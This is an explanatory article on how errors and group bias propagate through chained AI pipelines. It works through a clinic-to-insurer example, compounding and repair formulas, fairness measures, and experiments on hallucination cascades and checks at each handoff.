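# Error propagation and hidden bias in chained AI systems

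## What a chained AI system is, and what counts as error and bias

A chained AI system, or pipeline, uses the output of one model as the input of another. Organisations build chains because one model rarely covers a whole job, because a cheap model can handle the easy parts, or because separate companies own separate parts of the work. When an early model makes a mistake, a later model may treat it as true, which researchers call error propagation, or may correct it or turn it into a different kind of mistake. Unequal treatment can also pass from one model to the next. If a speech recogniser used to create medical records makes more mistakes with some accents than with others, some patients end up with worse records, and the difference affects every program that uses those records.

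### A clinic visit as a running example

A patient tells a doctor that her knee has hurt for six months and that physiotherapy did not help. The doctor wants a scan. A microphone in the room records the conversation, and four models then work in order:

1. A speech-recognition model turns the recording into a transcript.
2. A note-writing model turns the transcript into a clinical note.
3. A billing-code model turns the note into the standard codes with which clinics report diagnoses and procedures to insurers.
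4. The insurer's review model compares the codes and the note with the insurer's criteria and recommends approval or denial.

Each model in this chain is a stage, and a handoff is where one stage passes its output to the next. Speech recognition is upstream of the note (earlier in the chain), and the insurer's review is downstream (later).

Suppose the transcript lacks the sentence about physiotherapy. The note then mentions no earlier treatment, and the billing codes match the note. The insurer pays for a scan only after physiotherapy has failed, so its model recommends denial. The patient does not get her scan, even though three of the four models did their task correctly on the input they received.

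Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents, which are language models that plan, use tools and act over several steps. One team uses a chain of this kind to prepare insurance approvals for clinicians. In a fixed order, the system looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. A second model scores the confidence of each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The team can't quickly learn that an answer was wrong, because the evidence arrives later, as a financial loss or a delayed patient approval.

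A stage can also be a simple rule or a person, such as the doctor who signs the note. Some of the chains that did the most harm relied heavily on rules. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and officials then applied a strict rule under which a small mistake could cost a family its entire allowance. The central error in Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no learned model. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight, and treated the gap as a debt.

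### How designers arrange models and agents

The clinic example is a straight chain, in which the stages run once each in a fixed order. Other designs let a model choose the next step or have several models work in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines each of five such designs by specifying which agents can send messages to which others. The task of finding out whether a patient's insurance covers a knee scan can illustrate all five.

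A single agent with tools works in a loop. It searches the insurer's policy, decides to search the patient's record next, and continues until it has an answer. It uses only one language model, but each search result becomes an input to the next step, so an early wrong result can still propagate.

Independent agents answer the question separately and send their answers to an aggregator. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joins the answers without comparing them, so one agent's mistake stays in the final text. Many other systems take a majority vote instead, which lets two correct agents outvote a mistaken one.

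An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. It might have one worker read the policy and another read the patient's record, compare their reports, and assign a second round of work if the two conflict. The workers don't message each other. All the work passes through the orchestrator, which can catch a worker's mistake or add its own.

Debating agents have no orchestrator. Each receives the others' answers over several rounds, and the system stops when they agree or after a set number of rounds. Their agreement is a false consensus if they copied each other's answers and none of them checked the policy itself. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs the work but some workers can message each other directly.

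Kim and colleagues measured the overhead of coordination relative to a single agent at 58% for independent agents, 263% for debate, 285% for an orchestrator with workers and 515% for the hybrid.

Any of these designs can also contain a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs return as inputs. For example, if an insurer trains its next review model on the current model's decisions, any wrong denials are treated as correct in the training data.

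Companies appear to prefer simpler designs. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, people set the sequence of tasks in advance, and an agent had freedom only within each task. Some of these sequences had more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and that was in a sealed test environment.

### How common chained systems are

Nobody has published a reliable count of chained AI systems. The available surveys measure the use of AI in general or of agents, and their results differ widely because their questions and respondents differ.

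Official figures on business use of AI cover every kind of AI and don't distinguish chained systems from single chatbots. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, reported that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Adopters used an average of only 1.6 kinds of AI technology, and one in ten described its use as extensive.

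Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey was a consultancy's online questionnaire with 1,719 respondents, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the exact shares. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents to the survey reported scaling agents in information technology, 7% in human resources, and 5% in risk, legal and compliance work.

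Pan and colleagues come closest to counting chained systems. Of 22 deployed systems whose builders answered the question, 59% used more than one model. The sample is small and came largely from the researchers' professional networks in 2025, and the researchers warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of prevalence. Using several models also doesn't always mean chaining them. Some teams, for example, kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade had broken their workflow. A more reliable finding is that 68% of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

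In medicine, AI agents have developed faster than the evidence for them. Ardic (2026), a review of clinical agents, found mostly technical validation studies and proofs of concept, with little prospective evaluation in routine care.

### Random error, systematic error and group bias

Random error varies from case to case without a pattern. For example, a recogniser might get two words in every hundred wrong, and different words each time. Such errors tend to even out in an average over thousands of visits, but a single one can still harm a patient if the wrong word is the name of a drug.

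Systematic error recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. For example, a speech recogniser might write "hypertension" whenever a doctor says "hypotension". Collecting more recordings will not average this error out, and running the same model twice will not reveal it.

Group bias is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 4% of words wrong for 900 patients whose accents were common in its training data, and 14% wrong for 100 patients with other accents. If everyone speaks for about the same length of time, the overall error rate is 5%, which looks acceptable but hides that the second group's error rate is more than three times the first's. Each wrong word in the second group may be random, but the group's higher error rate is systematic.

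A system can be biased even when its error rate is the same for every group. A note-writing model might make one mistake in every twenty notes for both men and women, but leave symptoms out of the women's notes and add symptoms to the men's. A later step that approves or denies requests based on those notes would then wrongly deny some women and wrongly approve some men. Fairness measures therefore have to distinguish between types of mistake.

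Researchers compare a whole system with something simpler using an error amplification factor, which is the system's error divided by the error of a stated baseline. Kim and colleagues divide the share of tasks that a team of agents fails by the share that a single agent fails. If the team fails 25 tasks in 100 and the single agent fails 20, the factor is 1.25. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret the factor, because the same team might score below 1 against a weaker agent.

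### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is a legal term for a practice that is neutral on its face but leaves one protected group markedly worse off. If an employer sets a minimum height, and 60 of 100 male applicants but only 12 of 100 female applicants meet it, the rule has a disparate impact on women even though it never mentions sex. The doctrine began with the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which made the employer's intent irrelevant, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it.

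The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for "markedly". It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2016 edition) of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a company hires 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, which is below the threshold. The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are very small.

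The guidelines also describe a "bottom line" approach to processes with several stages, in which agencies look at the total process first and usually leave the components alone if the total shows no adverse impact. Suppose a résumé screener passes 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.75. An interview stage then accepts 40 of the 80 and 39 of the 60. The final ratio is 0.975, so the agencies would ordinarily not examine the screener, although it rejected twice as many people from group B as from group A. The approach is an enforcement policy, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse an employer from a claim about one discriminatory stage.

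In June 2026, US government lawyers concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. The opinion leaves in place the statute and private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the four-fifths guidelines. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action and January 2027 as the effective date.

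The opinion would require people who bring a claim to show that a specific hiring practice caused the unequal outcome. If four models and a recruiter all contributed to a rejection, the applicant would need to find out which of them was responsible, usually without access to any of the outputs passed between them.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

The four-fifths rule compares how often groups are successful and leaves aside who deserved to be. Two measures from computer science take that into account. Both appear in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Let Y = 1 if a person truly qualifies, let Ŷ = 1 if the model accepts that person, and let A be the person's group, 0 or 1. A model satisfies equalized odds if

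Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The model must accept qualified people at the same rate in both groups (the true-positive rate) and must also accept unqualified people at the same rate in both groups (the false-positive rate). Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true-positive rates.

An insurer's model might review scan requests from two groups, each with 100 patients who meet the criteria and 100 who do not. If it approves 90 of the qualified patients in each group, it satisfies equal opportunity. But if it also approves 10 of the unqualified patients in one group and 30 in the other, it fails equalized odds. If it instead approved 10 unqualified patients in each group, it would satisfy both conditions.

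A model can meet equalized odds and still fail the four-fifths test. Suppose 80 of 100 patients in group A qualify and 40 of 100 in group B, and the model approves 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified patients in each group. It approves 74 patients in group A and 42 in group B, a ratio of 0.57. Whether that is unfair depends on why fewer patients in group B qualify, which the formula doesn't measure.

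Summary scores can also hide bias. *FairBalance* (2021) describes a common one, the average odds difference, which averages two groups' gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. If one group's true-positive rate is 20 points higher and its false-positive rate is 20 points lower, the average is zero and the model looks fair, so an auditor has to check the gap in true-positive rates separately.

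Both conditions assume that Y is known, but in a chain Y often comes from an upstream stage. An auditor of the insurer's model would probably use the clinical note to decide which patients met the criteria. The woman with the bad knee would then count as unqualified, because her note mentions no physiotherapy, and the auditor would record her denial as correct.

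## How errors add up, cancel or get corrected along a chain

The simplest way to predict how often a chain succeeds is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If each of n steps is right with probability p, the whole chain is right with probability p^n. This assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds of a mistake at any other, and that no later step repairs it.

If each step is right 98% of the time, a ten-step chain is right about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a fifty-step chain about 36% of the time (0.98^50). Testing the fifty steps separately would give fifty scores of 98%, even though the chain fails in almost two cases out of three.

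The same formula gives the longest chain that still meets a target success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln s / ln p.

A chain has an even chance of success at about 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and at about 693 steps if each is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, but errors become ten times rarer, so the chain can be ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result to argue that small gains on short tests can bring large gains on long tasks.

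Most uses need better than an even chance of success. For a 90% chance, a chain with 99% accuracy per step can have only about 10 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy per step can have about 105.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Among models from 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Under the formula, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4.

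### When the same cases fail at several steps

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If they aren't, the accuracy of each step doesn't determine the accuracy of the chain, which also depends on how much the errors overlap. The ten-step chain with 98% accuracy per step is right 98% of the time if all ten steps fail on the same 2% of cases, but 80% of the time if no two steps ever fail on the same case. For fifty steps, the chain's accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

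When the stages of a chain fail on the same cases, fewer cases go wrong overall than if the same failures were spread across different cases. But the harm at every stage then falls on the same people, such as patients whose accents the speech recogniser handles badly.

Differences between cases can also make it hard to tell how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate as a baseline. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and a quarter of those that take two. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would predict, and in 2026 Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on.

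Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such success curves can't establish a decline in the risk of failure per step. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By the twenty-first step, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed.

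Zhao then tested whether a step is equally reliable in a short task and a long one. The models had to multiply a number by a given value, add another, and repeat with the result. The first 24 steps of each 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. In another experiment with the same model, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps.

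Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. A designer therefore can't simply use p measured on a short task to predict success on a long one.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The failure rate returned to the level of the short task. Splitting a long job may help if something verifies the value at the handoff. The experiments covered only two models and one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks.

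Agents show a similar pattern on longer jobs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long ones.

The study's evidence on the compounding formula is mixed. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts about 33% for tasks four times as long, but the model completed 22%. The study suggests that agents tend to persist in an error once they have made it. However, the ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, while the formula predicts about 34% from that short-task average. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that many of them did better than predicted.

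*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several kinds of task in 10,664 runs and found that task structure mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Among three families of step-by-step tasks, success fell fastest in one where a single misapplied edit made every later step wrong. Some long problems depend mainly on one good idea. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that the mathematical puzzles it studied often reward a single correct simplification more than a long, error-free derivation.

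### Errors that make later errors more likely

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant from step to step. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69.

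Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The fall therefore came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

The models might have become less accurate because the conversation grew too long, or because their earlier mistakes misled them. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

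The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected by length over 100 turns, but they still made more mistakes when the earlier text contained wrong answers.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Showing non-reasoning models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only if the task doesn't need older information. Asking models to recheck their work was less reliable. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

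More realistic tasks provide weaker evidence of the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their mistakes. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of each case. The controlled experiment tested models that read their own answers, so it doesn't show how strongly one model's mistakes affect a different model later in the chain.

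In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found deviations from the compounding formula in several directions. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple prediction that researchers compare with real results to see whether something else affects them.

In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was, and Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict what sets them off. The same average can come from a steady decline across all runs or from a mixture of good runs and severe failures, so an operator also needs to know how the results vary.

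### When later steps repair errors

The compounding formula also assumes that no step repairs an earlier mistake. A slightly larger model removes this assumption. At each step, let a correct state become wrong with probability e, and let a wrong state become correct with probability r. If a share w of cases is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

w′ = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)e.

The share stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, that is, when (1 − w)e = wr. Solving for w gives

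w = e / (e + r).

If each step makes 2% of the correct cases wrong and repairs 18% of the wrong ones, the share of wrong cases levels off at 10%. Without repair, 18% of cases would be wrong after ten steps and 64% after fifty. Even a repair rate of 2% would keep the share from rising above half.

An attempted repair can also spoil correct work, which raises the error rate e. Suppose a chain has an error rate of 2% and a repair rate of 6%, so 25% of cases are wrong in the long run. If a new reviewing model doubles the repair rate to 12% but raises the error rate to 5%, the long-run share of wrong cases rises to 29%.

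Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside evidence, and sometimes make it worse. Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own mistakes. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 started with 66% accuracy and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model started with 94% accuracy and corrected 16.7%. The strongest model's few remaining mistakes may have been harder to find. Correction worked better when a system had something else to check against, such as several alternative versions of a database query.

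In the clinic example, a note-writing model that receives only the transcript can't restore the missing sentence about physiotherapy, so its repair rate for this error is zero. A doctor who remembers the conversation could add it. The repair formula uses one rate for every error, so it doesn't capture this difference. It also classifies every state as right or wrong, so it doesn't capture how an error can change form at a handoff.

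### An experiment with chains of two and three models

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to hallucinations (claims a model makes without factual support) in chains of agents. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

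The researchers split the answers into separate claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and had a language model judge them. They combined the two methods to give each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support.

The three-agent chains reduced hallucination more than the two-agent chains did. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, an error amplification factor of 0.64 relative to the first answer. In the two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84.

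The three-agent chains reduced one measure of error, but their factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. If error means the shortfall from perfect accuracy, the amplification factor was about 1.10.

The changes to individual claims help to explain this result. The researchers tracked claims from each agent to the next and sorted the changes into categories:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
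|---|---:|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| An unsupported claim stayed in the answer | 21.3% |
| An unsupported claim became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| An unsupported claim became stronger | 7.3% |
| The next agent distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in another way | 1.6% |

Deleting a doubtful claim can lower the hallucination score, but the reader loses information if the claim was true.

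The lower final score may reflect LLaMA-3-70B's own behaviour as well as the benefit of a third agent. The published averages imply that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For example, LLaMA-3-70B's average score across the whole experiment is identical to the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains.

A separate test of different model orders supports both explanations. Chains that ended with LLaMA-3 had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so the other models' answers appear to have helped it when it went last.

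A single model that retrieved documents before answering had a higher hallucination score (0.352) than the three-agent chain, but also higher accuracy (0.815). It might be the better system for clinical notes, where a missing fact can be as dangerous as an invented one.

Jamshidi and colleagues model the score as h′ = αh + δ, where h is the previous agent's score, α is the share that persists and δ is the new error. If α is between 0 and 1, the score levels off at δ/(1 − α). The repair model has the same form, with α = 1 − e − r and δ = e. However, the experiment doesn't show where the score would level off. Jamshidi and colleagues planned to test chains of five and seven agents but report results only for two and three. In the three-agent chains, the score fell by about 0.07 at the first handoff and 0.08 at the second, so the improvement was not yet slowing down.

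### Errors that cancel and errors that return

When the output is an amount, errors can partly cancel even if no stage corrects them. Suppose ten stages each adjust an estimate of a patient's waiting time, and each adjustment is typically off by one minute. If the errors are random and independent, the final estimate is typically off by about three minutes (√10). If every stage instead makes the estimate one minute too long, the final error is ten minutes.

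Systematic errors can cancel too if they point in opposite directions. A note-writing model might leave out treatments that took place, while a billing-code model adds codes for treatments that didn't. The clinic's total bill could then be about right even though many individual records were wrong.

A feedback loop has the opposite effect, because an error can return and cause more errors. Suppose 100 wrong referrals lead to extra appointments, and those appointments produce 50 more wrong referrals. If the pattern continues, the next rounds add 25, then 12.5, and so on, until the total approaches 200. In general, if a fraction g of the error returns in each round, the original error grows by a factor of

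1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

Suppose a fraction g of an error returns each time it goes around a loop. If the loop runs indefinitely, the total error approaches 2 times the original when g is 0.5 and 10 times when g is 0.9. With g = 0.5, the total is 1.75 times the original after the error has returned twice, so an operator who breaks the loop early prevents some of the harm. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Predictive policing can contain a feedback loop, since patrols generate crime records that influence where later patrols go. In a network of agents, an error can return by several routes at once.

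*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulated AI tools for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals to estimate how much a loop might matter in primary care. The simulation was run 100 times on 1,000 synthetic patients. Some inputs came from published studies, including a 28% error rate in triage and an 8-point shift towards higher billing levels for visits.

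The study's "cascade amplification factor" takes simple addition as its baseline. A factor of 1.0 means that the tools' errors add up. A lower factor means that some of them cancel, and a higher one means that the combined error is larger than simple addition would give. The results were:

| Simulated system | Factor | Interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two adjacent tools, documentation and coding | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
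| Five tools without a loop | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
| Five tools with a loop from referrals to scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

About half of the error cancelled between the two adjacent tools. The five tools without a loop had almost exactly the error that simple addition predicts, so the chain's greater length alone did not cause disproportionate harm. Adding the loop more than doubled the factor. If the loop worked like the formula above, about 55% of the error would have to return in each round.

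Some of the simulated harm was financial, but in the full system about 61% of it concerned patient care, mainly because patients missed interventions they needed. People usually regard administrative tools as less risky than tools that help doctors make clinical decisions, partly because they evaluate each tool alone.

The result shows what harm could occur under the assumed error rates and the assumed effect of wrong referrals on later scheduling. It does not measure harm in real clinics. The intervals describe variation among runs that share these assumptions, so they would not reveal a mistake in the assumptions. A clinic could check the most important assumption by counting how many wrong referrals lead to another appointment, and how many of those appointments end in another wrong referral.

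## What happens to an error when one model hands over to the next

A wrong result may become harder to check when it changes form at a handoff. The next model usually receives only the text or code that the previous model produced, without the evidence behind it.

### What the next model doesn't receive

In the clinic example, the speech recogniser might rate "six weeks" and "six months" as about equally likely and choose "six weeks". The transcript contains only the chosen words, so the note-writing model doesn't receive the alternative. The doctor then says that the cartilage could be torn. The note may list a torn cartilage, leaving out the "could be" and whether the doctor saw signs of a tear or inferred it from the patient's story. The billing code records only the diagnosis, so the insurer's model can't distinguish a guess from a finding.

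*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loss comes from the format of the handoff. An agent that only slightly prefers one search query to another passes on the same query as an agent that is certain. In the paper's tests, downstream models were less overconfident when they also received a signal of the upstream model's uncertainty. A single confidence score helps only partly, because it doesn't show where the doubt comes from or what to do about it. A score can also become separated from the claim it describes, as *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) points out. If a note contains three findings and a single "70% confident", the next model may not know which finding is doubtful.

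*Lost in Communication* (Emde, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied four standard measures of uncertainty to an agent and to the orchestrator that relayed its reply. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content stayed the same. An operator who measures only the last model's confidence could therefore miss doubt that arose earlier.

Information about sources disappears in a similar way. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects. In each set, several pages repeated a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. GPT-4o recognised the weak source in 97 of the 100 sets when asked directly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label about the source reduced that number to 3.

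Models can also use labels to pass on the difference between observation and inference. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes marking each stored claim as an observation, an attributed report or a hypothesis. But models don't always assign such labels correctly. Jiao and colleagues described to models a chain of people who passed on a fact, and asked who had witnessed it, who had heard it from the witness and who had heard it second-hand. GPT-4o made no mistakes when the chain was described in ordinary prose. When the researchers instead listed who had told whom, its accuracy fell to 25% by the sixth step.

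A claim's meaning may change as it passes from one model to the next. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through five agents, each of which summarised the previous agent's text. When the same model filled all five positions, 62.7% of claims kept their original meaning. In a chain of five different models, only 31.3% did, while 28.9% gained extra information and 20.7% contradicted the original. More than half of the drop in preserved claims in the mixed chain happened at the fourth model, Mistral 7B, so one weak stage may explain much of the difference between the two chains.

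Cao and Dou then had the agents pass along a record of each claim's source, evidence and support status. In the chains that used one model throughout, more than 96% of claims kept their meaning at every stage. With this record, agents also had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it exactly, so the benefit may not come entirely from the information about sources. Agents also damaged some records. Between 84% and 94% were complete at each stage, so about 60% would stay intact through all five stages if the failures were independent.

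Agents also don't often send each other evidence that they have checked their work. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 41,330 exchanges among teams of three agents. Most messages contained an answer and the reasoning for it. Verification appeared in 30–44% of messages in debates, but in at most 1.2% of messages in one of the two sequential designs. Performance fell significantly when the researchers removed either reasoning or verification from the messages.

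### One wrong figure in a financial report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies a chain of four agents that analyses company accounts. A Researcher copies figures from official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's output.

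In the paper's illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, although the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruption. The Reviewer, which has no access to the filings, approves the analysis as well structured.

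A person with the filing can check the $71.2 billion by looking up one number. To check the 8.3%, they need figures for two years and have to repeat the calculation. The explanation about supply chains is even harder to check, because it contains no number and sounds plausible. The example's figures imply that costs were about $65.7 billion a year earlier, so the true figure would mean they fell by about 4%. The Writer's output explains a rise that didn't happen, and correcting the $71.2 billion in the final text would leave that explanation in place.

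To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions about real filings. They inserted 346 errors into the Researcher's output, changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two detectors then examined every agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures, while a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

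| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when figures became calculations, and fell again when calculations became prose. The Reviewer changed little. At the end, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%. Singh and Pawar count these as having survived undetected, but some may have disappeared because the Writer left the number out. In a later experiment without checks, only 65.9% of the errors remained in the Writer's text.

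Better detectors caught more errors but still missed some. When four other models examined the Researcher's output, detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, since a cost figure for a large company can be 15% too high and still look normal. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen3.5-397B would find only 60–65% of the errors in the final text, but they did not test this.

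### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar next compared three versions of the chain, this time with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a check after each of the first three agents. The checks used the same program to compare numbers with reference values. When a check at a handoff found an error, it added a correction for the next agent.

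| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without an inserted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The final check could detect errors but not correct them, so the 2.3-point improvement is probably random variation between runs. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their experiment also changed whether anyone could act on the check's result. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for revision.

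Checking at each handoff lowered the quality score, mostly because it left gaps in the text. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the later agent removed the wrong number without inserting the right one. However, the model that gave the score assessed only whether the text was consistent, so it could rate a smooth report with a false figure above an accurate report with a gap.

Singh and Pawar also give an escape rate for each handoff, which is the share of errors that its check misses. The rates are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Their product predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but 16.2% survived in the experiment. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that the program failed to match after an agent rounded or reformatted them.

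A more basic problem is that the three rates can't be multiplied. That would require each rate to cover only the errors that the earlier checks had missed, but the width of the published confidence intervals suggests that each rate covers all 346 errors. The second check flagged 51.7% of the errors, but nearly all of these were errors that the first check had already flagged and the Analyst had repeated. The first check flagged 75.4% and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the last two found only about 6% of the errors that the first had missed.

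The 23.7% from the earlier experiment is the share of errors that two detectors missed in the final text of a chain with different agents and no corrections. It is close to the 23.1% that none of the three checks flagged, but the two figures are not directly connected.

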